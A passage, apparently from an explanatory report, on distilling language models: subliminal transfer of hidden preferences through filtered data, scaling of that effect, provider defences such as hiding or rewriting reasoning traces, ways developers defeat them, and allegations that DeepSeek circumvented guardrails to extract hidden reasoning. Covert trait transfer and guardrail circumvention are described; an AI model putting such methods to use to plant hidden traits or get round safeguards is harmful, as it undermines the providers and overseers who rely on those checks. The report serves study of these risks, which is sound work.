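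It is less obvious why learning to favour the same numbers should make a student favour cats. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the case in which teacher and student start from the same parameters. In a simplified form, suppose the student has parameters $\theta$ and the teacher has $\theta + \delta$, where the small change $\delta$ produces the love of cats. On some prompt about numbers, their outputs differ by roughly $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each parameter affects the output. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by $\eta J^{\top}J\delta$, where $\eta$ is a small positive step size. Multiplying this movement by $\delta$ shows whether it points towards the teacher:

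$$\delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top} J \delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the step never leads away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. Learning the teacher's numbers also pulls the student towards everything else that $\delta$ changed. The argument covers only a small step and doesn't predict how strong the preference for cats will become. It also requires the student and teacher to share a starting point. Otherwise, the same parameter would have a different function in each model, and a step that brought their numbers closer could leave the student's preference unchanged.

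### Between different base models

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the number experiment between OLMo and Qwen models with three animals. When OLMo taught Qwen, the share of the student's answers naming cats fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, and it also named dogs and tigers less often. When Qwen taught OLMo, cats rose from 1.5% to 1.7% and dogs from 11.9% to 13.2%, while tigers fell. The researchers concluded that no transfer had occurred.

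Rival companies' models usually don't share the starting point that the argument requires. Anthropic and Alibaba, for example, each pretrain their own models, so lists of numbers written by Claude should have little effect on Qwen's preferences. The result matters more to a company that distils its own models, or to two companies that build on the same open base model.

Tang and colleagues found that transfer doesn't strictly require a shared base model. They ran thousands of fine-tunings with different settings and counted a run as a success if the student's probability of naming the animal exceeded that of every control student, which had trained on a neutral model's numbers. When a Pythia teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the median rise among the successes was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both their initial parameters and the order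 of their pretraining data, 19% succeeded, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% succeeded, with a median rise of 2.5 points. Chance alone would have produced far fewer successes, so the effect is real but usually small. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

When the student wrote the text itself and the teacher supplied its full probabilities for every token, a preference did pass between different base models in 26 of 30 pairings. A customer who receives only text from an API can't train a student this way.

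A teacher model's preferences seem to pass to different models more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In a 2026 experiment called phantom transfer, Draganov and colleagues had a teacher that favours, say, the United Kingdom answer everyday requests, then filtered out every answer that seemed to refer to the country. Students from other model families still picked up the preference. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) links such transfer to the wide range of subjects in the prompts. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) points out that explanations that rely on the teacher and student sharing a starting point can't account for it.

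*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up work which found that the filtered answers still held faint traces of the preference. People and language models could often identify the preference by reading the answers. In phantom transfer between different companies' models, the student therefore probably learns mostly from meaning that the filter missed. Text can also carry patterns that someone put there on purpose, such as watermarks, and students can learn these too.

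In nearly all this work, the trait passed to the student is a preference, which is much simpler than an ability. Dubiński and colleagues argue in *Beyond owls* (2026) that subliminal learning can also transfer learned capabilities. Feng and colleagues consider it an open question which complex behaviours can be transferred this way.

### How the effect grows with more examples

Li and colleagues' measurements roughly match the flattening curve of the worked example. They trained their student on between 4,000 and 64,000 of R1's traces. Training on about 16,000 raised its average score from 54.2% to 69.4%, and larger sets brought further, smaller gains. These averages are uncertain by several points. The student trained on a separate set of 17,000 R1 traces averaged about 73% on the same four tests.

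Training on more traces from QwQ did not clearly help the student. The fully fine-tuned student scored 33.3% on AIME with both 7,000 and 17,000 traces, while its scores on the other tests rose or fell slightly. The same student scored 56.7% with 17,000 traces from R1, a much larger model, so switching to a better teacher raised its AIME score more than adding 10,000 QwQ traces did.

A student model can score higher than its teacher. The student that trained on 4,600 of QwQ's traces averaged 66.3% on the four mathematics tests, while QwQ averaged 64.2%. Li and colleagues had kept only traces with correct answers, which may explain the student's higher score, but a gap of two points may also be noise.

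For hidden preferences, the relation with quantity can look more like a threshold, and researchers have disagreed about it. Nief and colleagues called the phenomenon a fragile artifact of LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons, disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model, and depended heavily on context. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

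Feng and colleagues disagree, arguing that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for add-ons of every size. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each size, the smallest add-ons transmitted the preference best. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters fine-tuned. With 500,000 lists, the effect was strong in both kinds of student. These figures come from whichever learning rate produced the strongest preference, so they may overstate the effect a developer would get by accident.

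The results for the fully fine-tuned student resemble the case in which a collection of answers seems worthless until it is large enough. A researcher who stopped at 25,800 lists would have concluded that this kind of training transmits nothing.

The extra lists also had to be new rather than repeated. When Feng and colleagues trained students with large add-ons on the same 10,000 lists 40 times, the students showed a weaker preference than after two passes through 25,800 lists. They suggest that a student can memorise a small set, but that with a large set it is simpler to learn whatever produced the numbers. Variety matters less when the teacher supplies full probabilities. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with such a teacher, a few hundred texts, each used many times, gave about 90% of the effect of 20,000. An outside developer who receives only text should therefore want many different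 exchanges.

A teacher with a stronger preference didn't always pass on more of it. In 5 of the 30 pairings where the teacher supplied full probabilities, a teacher from a different base model transmitted more of the preference than a teacher built from the student's own base model, despite having a weaker preference. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one with up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. Tang and colleagues infer that transmitting a preference and acquiring one are separate abilities. Whether the same holds for skills such as programming is unknown.

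### Subjects missing from the training data

Early evidence suggested that a student model improves only at what the answers are about, as a provider might hope. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models improved only on questions like those in their training data.

Training on reasoning traces had more mixed results. Li and colleagues also tested their students outside mathematics and programming. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the original student scored 74.1%. After training on QwQ's traces, it scored between 78.4% and 79.8%, although the traces dealt only with mathematics and programming problems. Some of that gain may come from MMLU's mathematics and science questions. R1's traces barely changed the score. But QwQ's traces lowered the student's score for following precise instructions, from 78.7% to between 70.6% and 75.8%. Its score on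 school mathematics problems in several languages also fell, from 42.3% to between 30.1% and 33.0%, although these problems were easier than the competition problems it had trained on.

Anthropic makes a much broader claim in its September 2026 report. It says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model could help someone achieve dangerous capabilities, including in biology and cyber operations, even when the exchanges used for training contained little about those subjects. The company argues that general reasoning drives performance on nearly every task, so a student that acquires it improves in many fields at once. It also says that distillation significantly improved coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns described in the report had collected.

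Anthropic published no data with these statements. It didn't name the student model or the test, or give the number of exchanges or any scores, so readers can't tell how large the gain was or how much "little" was. The claim is plausible given the MMLU result, but nobody outside the company can check it in this form. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. They report that students improved in a harmful subject that the researchers had left out of the training data, and that the gain grew with the teacher's strength and the amount of data.

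Anthropic adds that the safeguards on its models don't carry over to a student. Gudibande and colleagues, however, had found that their students wrote less toxic text the more of ChatGPT's answers they trained on. Both can be true, because a student can learn to imitate polite refusals, but a separate program that screens requests before they reach the teacher leaves no text to imitate. A developer who doesn't want refusals can also delete them from the training set.

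### What these experiments imply for frontier models

The students in the experiments that report full results are small by current standards. Li and colleagues' largest had 32 billion parameters, and much of the work on hidden preferences used Pythia models with 160 million. A laboratory accused of distilling Claude would be training a far more capable model, and the experiments suggest that a student's capability has two opposite effects on how much it gains. A strong student already agrees with the teacher on most tokens, so each answer corrects less. But it also has more ability for the traces to bring out, and the students that gained least in Li and colleagues' comparison were weak ones. Training increasingly capable students on the same teacher's answers, up to near the teacher's level, would show which effect is larger, but none of these studies did that.

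The teachers, R1 and QwQ, also differ from commercial models because they are open and display their full traces. The measured gains may not apply where a provider hides its traces. Laboratories also put their models through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. That later stage might have taught the student the same habits anyway, or it might work much better on a student already trained on the teacher's traces.

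Most of these studies compare a student trained on the teacher's text with one that wasn't. In the worked example, that comparison corresponds to the full 38.6 points, not the 8.6 that depended on one provider's policy. To estimate the smaller figure, researchers would also have to train a student, with the same effort, on the best substitute. Li and colleagues' short solutions come closest to such a substitute in these studies, but a serious developer would have better ones.

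The mechanism probably doesn't depend on size, because frontier models learn from the same loss as the 32-billion-parameter student that improved on traces full of random digits. Only a few companies have the means to measure how many points a model already near the frontier would gain this way. Anthropic says it has studied the question but hasn't released the numbers.

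## Experiments on hiding or rewriting outputs

The traces with random digits were nearly useless to a reader, but a student model still learned from them. Researchers looking for defences against distillation want text that stays almost as useful to readers but from which a student model learns much less. If such text exists, an answer's value to readers is separate from its value as training data. Providers already try to limit distillation by hiding their models' reasoning, and researchers have tested ways of altering it.

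### Why providers show summaries

Providers show a summary instead of the full trace partly to prevent distillation. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) point out in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that traces can also reveal the instructions a business gave the model, the provider's safety policies or private information.

The reasoning summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini have a median length of about 592 tokens, and the hidden traces are typically about four times as long. In one example, the summary for a problem about vectors outlines a plan to compute two sums, set up a proportion and solve the equations, but includes none of that work. The summary therefore gives a student model the rough approach but no calculation to train on, though the answer that follows contains a short derivation.

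### Answers, summaries and reconstructed reasoning

Zhang and colleagues measured how much protection this gives. They needed a teacher whose true reasoning traces they could see, so they used DeepSeek's R1 and had another model summarise its traces. They collected R1's responses to 10,000 questions in mathematics, science, programming and logic. The students were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

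Some student models trained on reasoning traces that a separate model reconstructed from R1's answers and summaries. That separate model had learned what detailed reasoning looks like from a model far weaker than R1. The table gives percentage accuracy on MATH500 (competition problems) and JEEBench (physics, chemistry and mathematics).

| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Llama, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, JEEBench |
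|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 42.1 | 28.3 | 16.6 |
| Answers alone | 61.0 | 44.0 | 21.6 | 17.2 |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0 | 45.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| Answers and reconstructed traces | 71.8 | 50.2 | 36.3 | 24.2 |
| Answers and true traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |

Hiding the traces works well against a developer who trains on whatever the provider returns. Qwen did worse after training on answers and summaries than it had before, and Llama gained less than four points on either test.

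In two cases, training on reconstructed traces gave about half the gain of training on the true ones, so hiding still protected the other half. Qwen's JEEBench score rose by 15.4 points with the true traces and 8.0 with the reconstructed ones, and Llama's MATH500 score rose by 17.5 and 8.1. For Llama on JEEBench, hiding protected none of the gain. Qwen's MATH500 score hardly rose with the true traces, so that case doesn't measure how much hiding protects. In programming, Qwen gained 4.3 points from true traces and 2.0 from reconstructed ones, while Llama got worse with every kind of training data.

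Reconstruction helped the students much less without the summaries. When the reconstructing model had only R1's answers, Qwen reached 29.7% on JEEBench and Llama 44.8% on MATH500, only slightly above their scores before training. The untrained student is the better comparison because training on answers alone often harmed the students. Zhang and colleagues call reconstruction without summaries effective because it generally beat training on answers alone. But the gains over the untrained students were small enough that a provider that also withheld summaries would have kept most of its protection against a developer with only a weak model for reconstruction.

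The reconstructed traces could teach the students without matching what R1 had written. In a further test, the reconstructing model learned from R1's own traces, and the students sometimes learned more from its reconstructions than from the originals. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because R1's traces contain dead ends, while a model that already has the answer writes reasoning with fewer of them.

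### A commercial teacher and its substitutes

The researchers then used GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench after training on reconstructions that relied on the weak model, compared with 19.7% after training on the weak model's own traces. The difference shows that GPT-5.4 mini's outputs helped. But Qwen had scored 28.3% before any of this training, so the developer would have gained only 3.3 points.

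With R1 in place of the weak model, Qwen reached 43.7%, the same score it got from training on R1's traces alone. On MATH500, using GPT-5.4 mini's outputs gave Qwen 3.8 points more than R1's traces did, but gave Llama 7.2 points less. R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests and anyone can download it, so it is a realistic version of the second teacher in the worked example. Hiding GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning therefore did little to hinder a developer who could use R1 instead. Hiding matters more when the hidden teacher is much stronger than any open one, but that case is harder to study because outsiders usually can't see the true traces.

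Further training can also change how well hiding works. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious developer wouldn't stop at fine-tuning. In their tests on models with up to 3 billion parameters, distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked better than either alone. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone didn't teach these small models the same habits in mathematics, but it leaves the question open for larger models and other subjects.

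The researchers compared two Llama students with 3 billion parameters, one trained on full traces and the other on traces reconstructed from summaries. The second did worse after fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap on the two harder mathematics tests. Both did better than a student that had received only reinforcement learning. The results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The researchers had extracted those models' full traces by a method they reported to the companies.

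Reinforcement learning can reward a correct attempt only if the student sometimes makes one. Distillation increases the number of problems the student solves at least once in many attempts, even if imperfect traces also teach it some mistakes. Reinforcement learning then makes those successes more frequent. A reconstructed trace can therefore be nearly as useful as a true one if it enables the student to solve a problem even occasionally. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only small students on mathematics, and that summaries of larger models' reasoning might reveal more or less.

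### Choosing tokens that teach badly

A provider can change which tokens go into the trace instead of removing it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed doing this while the teacher generates the trace. The provider doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy student, as a stand-in.

For each token $v$ that could come next, the method estimates what one training step on that token would do to the proxy. Let $\phi$ be the proxy's parameters, $\phi_v$ its parameters after the step, and $\ell$ its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. The harm done by the token is

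$$\Delta(v) = \ell(\phi_v) - \ell(\phi)$$

A positive value means that learning to write $v$ would make the proxy worse at the task. The software then draws the next token with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p(v)}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta(v)\right)$$

where $p(v)$ is the teacher's own probability for the token and $T$ is the temperature. The first term favours tokens the teacher finds plausible, which helps keep its answers right, and the second favours tokens that teach badly. The provider sets the balance with $\lambda$. At zero, the teacher writes as usual.

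Running a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. For a small step of size $\eta$, however,

$$\Delta(v) \approx \eta\,\nabla \ell(\phi) \cdot \nabla \log q_\phi(v)$$

where $q_\phi(v)$ is the proxy's probability for the token. The same product also describes how the probability of $v$ would change if the proxy's parameters moved in the direction that makes it worse at mathematics. So the provider makes one slightly worsened copy of the proxy in advance. At each position, it runs both versions and checks which tokens the worsened copy favours more than the original does. Writing those tokens pulls a student towards the worsened copy.

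Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on R1's output. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, each with about 3 billion parameters. The method still worked, so it didn't depend on the proxy and student coming from the same company. The teacher could keep about 70% accuracy while its traces left the student worse than if it had never trained on them. When they got the same effect by raising the temperature, which makes the text more random, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

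### A student that chooses its examples

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the same three models and added a student that received the same traces but gave more weight during training to those that looked most useful for improving its performance.

They also tried a simpler defence called product of experts, which draws the teacher's tokens in proportion to

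$$p(v)^{1-\gamma}\, q_\phi(v)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the weaker proxy influences the result. The formula suppresses tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does. A student like the proxy would have the most to learn from those tokens.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. Times are relative to the undefended teacher.

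| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Student that weights traces | Time to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6 |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9 |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3 |

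On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's score by 23 points but the other student's by only 5, about as much as the teacher's own score fell. On MATH, the passive student lost about 6 points and the other student 2, but a difference that small is uncertain because there were only three runs and they varied widely. Roughly a quarter of the apparent protection remained against the second student, which only weighed the text it already had. Allouah and colleagues therefore describe their leakage figures as a lower bound.

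The teacher can also score well when its output is damaged in ways a reader would notice at once. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples, a customer asks how much a painter earned this month. The trace begins by repeating the word "fiber" and describes the model's main role as providing requests in a computer protocol. It then solves the problem correctly, so the test counts it as a success. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* also objects to judging a defence by the teacher's accuracy alone.

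 The method proposed in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) aims to keep the reasoning fluent as well as correct.

### Rewriting finished traces

A provider can also let the teacher reason normally and have a second model rewrite the trace before the customer sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, using the same teacher as Savani and colleagues, with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter. An automated search tried different instructions for the rewriter and kept those that most reduced the accuracy of three proxy students. The winning instruction was to use formal, densely technical vocabulary that would make the reasoning less clear to non-specialists.

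The final students were different from the proxies. Their accuracy, in per cent, fell sharply:

| Student | GSM8K, original traces | GSM8K, rewritten traces | MATH, original traces | MATH, rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 30.1 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 57.7 | 8.6 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 74.9 | 13.6 | 44.2 | 13.7 |

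Rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 88.8% to 91.6%, because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. But the rewriter was about 17 times as large as the teacher, and a frontier provider has no model that much stronger than its best one. With a rewriter the size of the teacher, the teacher's accuracy fell to 88.1% and the larger Llama student scored 30.2%, a loss of 27.5 points compared with 49.1 under the larger rewriter. In the test closest to a frontier provider's position, gpt-oss-120b was both teacher and rewriter. The teacher's accuracy went from 93.5% to 93.3%, while the student's still fell from 54.5% to 19.9%.

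Ma and colleagues observe that stronger students lose more. This is true in points, but on GSM8K all three students kept between 15% and 20% of their original score, so the stronger ones lost more mostly because they started with higher scores. Two more capable students, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also got worse. All of these students are much smaller than a model that a frontier laboratory would train.

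The loss to readers is less certain. A language model graded 150 traces from 1 to 5 for coherence, naturalness and readability. The originals averaged 4.01, the rewritten ones 3.83, and those from antidistillation sampling 2.71. By this measure, rewriting makes traces less useful to student models with little loss to readers. But a language model can process dense technical prose easily, and the rewriting instruction deliberately made the text harder for non-specialists. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can considerably reduce the traces' quality. A mathematician might lose little, but a pupil learning how to solve a word problem could lose most of the explanation.

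Other methods try to remove only what readers don't need. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that traces are full of self-talk. It conveys little reasoning, but the student model assigns it low probabilities, so it affects training far more than it helps a reader. The method removes self-talk and puts each intermediate conclusion before the steps that support it. Human judges confirmed that the information survived. According to Ma and colleagues, though, the method has a limited effect on students. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that traces without sentences such as "wait" kept most of their training value.

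Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, instead remove sentences that strongly influence what the model writes next but repeat content found elsewhere in the trace. The trace stays legible, and the method hindered distillation from two teacher models into four student models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

### When the developer fights back

A developer that suspects a defence can clean the text before training on it, and antidistillation sampling works poorly against such cleaning. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that deleting repetitive passages recovered much of the student's lost accuracy. At every setting that left the teacher reasonably accurate, training on the cleaned traces made the student better than it had been without distillation.

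Asking questions more than once helped further and, at the milder settings, restored nearly all of the gain. Providers can't easily prevent this, because honest customers will also ask again when a defence gives them wrong answers. Libon and colleagues also showed that one optional feature of some providers' interfaces removed most of the remaining protection. Anthropic has withdrawn that feature from its recent models.

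Reinforcement learning weakened the defence too. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at three settings, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the first two settings performed almost as well as one trained on unaltered traces. Only the third setting had a lasting effect, and few customers would pay for a model that had lost so much accuracy.

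Rewriting has held up in more of its tests. When Ma and colleagues ran the rewritten traces through a paraphrasing program, the student got even worse, probably because paraphrasing broke up the structure of the reasoning. Giving more weight to the most informative steps didn't help the student either. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) reports a similar result for a defence that alters the style of the traces, tested against a stronger paraphraser that can reorder sentences and work across whole paragraphs.

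These tests are weaker than the ones antidistillation sampling failed. Both paraphrasers reword or rearrange text without working through the problem, whereas a capable general-purpose language model might restate the reasoning plainly. Ma and colleagues also measured their students right after fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. *DistillGuard* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, likewise tested them only against developers who did not try to get round them, and presents its results as upper bounds on the protection.

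Altering a trace also can't give more protection than hiding it, provided the answers stay the same. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a competitor can always discard the altered trace and reconstruct one from the answer. Ma and colleagues found that student models trained on final answers alone did about as badly as those trained on rewritten traces, but they didn't try reconstructing traces.

Hiding and altering traces mostly make distillation harder, rather than impossible, for a developer who makes a moderate effort. In the experiments on antidistillation sampling, such an effort left between a small part and about a quarter of the measured protection. How much protection would remain with rewriting is unknown.

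### What readers lose

A customer who sees only a summary can't check the reasoning behind an answer. If a model gets a tax calculation wrong, the full trace may show that it used last year's rate, while the summary may show only that it applied the relevant rate. OpenAI's customers still pay for the hidden text, and its interface reports the number of reasoning tokens for billing. Showing an altered trace may also be dishonest if the customer takes it for the model's own reasoning.

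The loss is smaller for people who only want the result. Many would rather read a 600-token summary than a 2,500-token trace with its false starts, and the summary also keeps passwords and other private details in the trace from people who shouldn't see them.

Some of a trace's training value thus lies in text that most readers would skip, which a provider can easily remove. The rest is harder to separate from what users need. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for the steps of a proof. A rival collecting training data may send the same request, and leaving out steps would hurt both the researcher and the rival.

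Nearly all the experiments used mathematics problems, where the final answer is often a single number and almost all the useful training text is in the trace. For the repaired sorting function, by contrast, the visible answer has to include the corrected code, the tests for empty and repeated lists, and the explanation of the fault, because the customer needs all three. Hiding the trace would still withhold the model's false starts and its reasons for checking one thing before another, but the student could train on everything the customer had asked for.

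## The allegations against DeepSeek and its replies

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the student had trained on. Outsiders rarely know this about a commercial model, because developers keep their training data private and providers keep their customers' traffic private. The longest public dispute over whether a company trained on a competitor's answers concerns DeepSeek, whose R1 model was the teacher in several of the experiments. Since January 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, a committee of the US Congress and three federal agencies have made claims against DeepSeek.

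The claims differ in how much they would prove if true. Even if DeepSeek's staff collected a model's answers, they may not have trained a released model on them. If they did, that training may have improved the released model a lot or very little.

### The claims of early 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a general chat model, in late December 2024. R1, built on the same base model, followed on 20 January 2025 and matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek's app soon became the top free iPhone app. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI then said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and that it had investigated DeepSeek, among other companies. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed might be linked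 to DeepSeek extract a large amount of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the account records or the prompts.

Users had meanwhile noticed that V3 sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT. This proves little, because the web contains many of ChatGPT's answers, and a model trained on them can learn to call itself ChatGPT even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request.

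Simple copying also does not easily explain R1's long reasoning traces. OpenAI showed customers a summary of o1's reasoning but withheld the raw trace, so ordinary customers could not train on it. DeepSeek would have had to bypass that protection or reconstruct the reasoning from answers and summaries, as Zhang and colleagues later did with other models. It could still have used OpenAI's models for other purposes, such as writing ordinary answers or grading.

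*DeepSeek Unmasked*, an April 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. In a statement included in the report, OpenAI was more specific than the January claims had been. It said that DeepSeek employees had circumvented its models' guardrails to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data. If true, this would explain how DeepSeek obtained reasoning that o1 normally hid. But the allegation rested on OpenAI's own account of records that outsiders could not examine.

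### DeepSeek's account in *Nature*

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training data for V3-Base, the pretrained model on which both V3 and R1 were built. The researchers say they used only plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data (text written by a model for training). They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from these indirectly. They also say they did not intentionally include synthetic data from OpenAI in the "cooldown", the final phase of pretraining. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, repeats this statement word for word.

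The referees also asked about OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). The referees could not check this directly because DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

The paper's best evidence is a model called R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues trained it from V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, with no example responses and no teacher model. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer, or for code that passed its tests, and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training method then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

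$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

This is the earlier $r - b$, with the group's average as the baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question.

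The researchers repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches.

This is strong evidence against the idea that R1's mathematical ability had to come from another company's traces, but it isn't conclusive, because the method needs a base model that already gets some answers right. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the paper's referees, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that training can turn a correct answer among the model's top 15 guesses into its top guess. Some of V3-Base's initial ability may have come from other models' answers on the web, but any company that crawled the same pages would have benefited equally, without sending a provider any requests.

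DeepSeek also released R1-Zero's parameters, so outsiders can check the model's scores but not its training history. Another referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had never trained on examples from OpenAI, but he thought other laboratories' replications suggested that DeepSeek's method worked well enough without that data.

### What R1-Zero leaves open

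R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to read. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base, fine-tuned it on thousands of conversational examples of reasoning, and applied reinforcement learning. It then repeated both steps, using both reasoning and general requests. The paper's scores for the two finished models show where the extra stages helped.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | Difference (points) |
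|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 79.8 | +1.9 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 95.9 | 97.3 | +1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 50.0 | 65.9 | +15.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 53.3 | +41.1 |
| IF-Eval (following precise instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 | +36.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 24.7 | 87.6 | +62.9 |

R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability. R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, editing code and answering general requests, and fine-tuning on another model's ordinary answers could help teach these skills. If DeepSeek did use American models for R1, the later training stages that added these skills are the most likely place.

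DeepSeek's answer to the referees concerned reasoning examples, so it doesn't establish where the others came from. The general examples came partly from V3's fine-tuning data. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote those answers and human annotators checked them. For grading, Guo and colleagues report that they had V3 compare pairs of answers to general requests four times each, averaged the results, and trained a reward model on 66,000 such pairs. On this account, DeepSeek used its own models for the work that OpenAI accused it of giving to OpenAI's models.

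Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may use several graders and describe only one. DeepSeek could support its account by letting an independent examiner see its fine-tuning data, and OpenAI could do the same with its logs. A commentary on the *Nature* paper, introduced in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, faults the paper's disclosure of training data as opaque.

### The claims of February 2026

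OpenAI returned to the subject in a letter to the same House committee dated 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes the letter as accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' capabilities. OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies got round its restrictions by using unauthorised resellers and third-party routers (services that pass requests on to a model). It also described a shift from extracting reasoning traces to more elaborate methods that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. The quoted passages about these methods refer to "Chinese actors" and "Chinese companies" in general, so they add little to the case against DeepSeek.

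Eleven days later Anthropic gave the first public count, attributing over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, about 1% of the total for the three companies it accused. Besides requesting reasoning and grading, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic inferred that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. DeepSeek could use thousands of sample rewordings as training text, even though its staff probably already knew which topics were censored.

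Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek through data attached to their requests. This allegation is more specific than OpenAI's of January 2025, but Anthropic published none of the underlying data. It also did not date the exchanges or name any DeepSeek model trained on them, so the count of exchanges is not evidence about R1, which had come out a year earlier.

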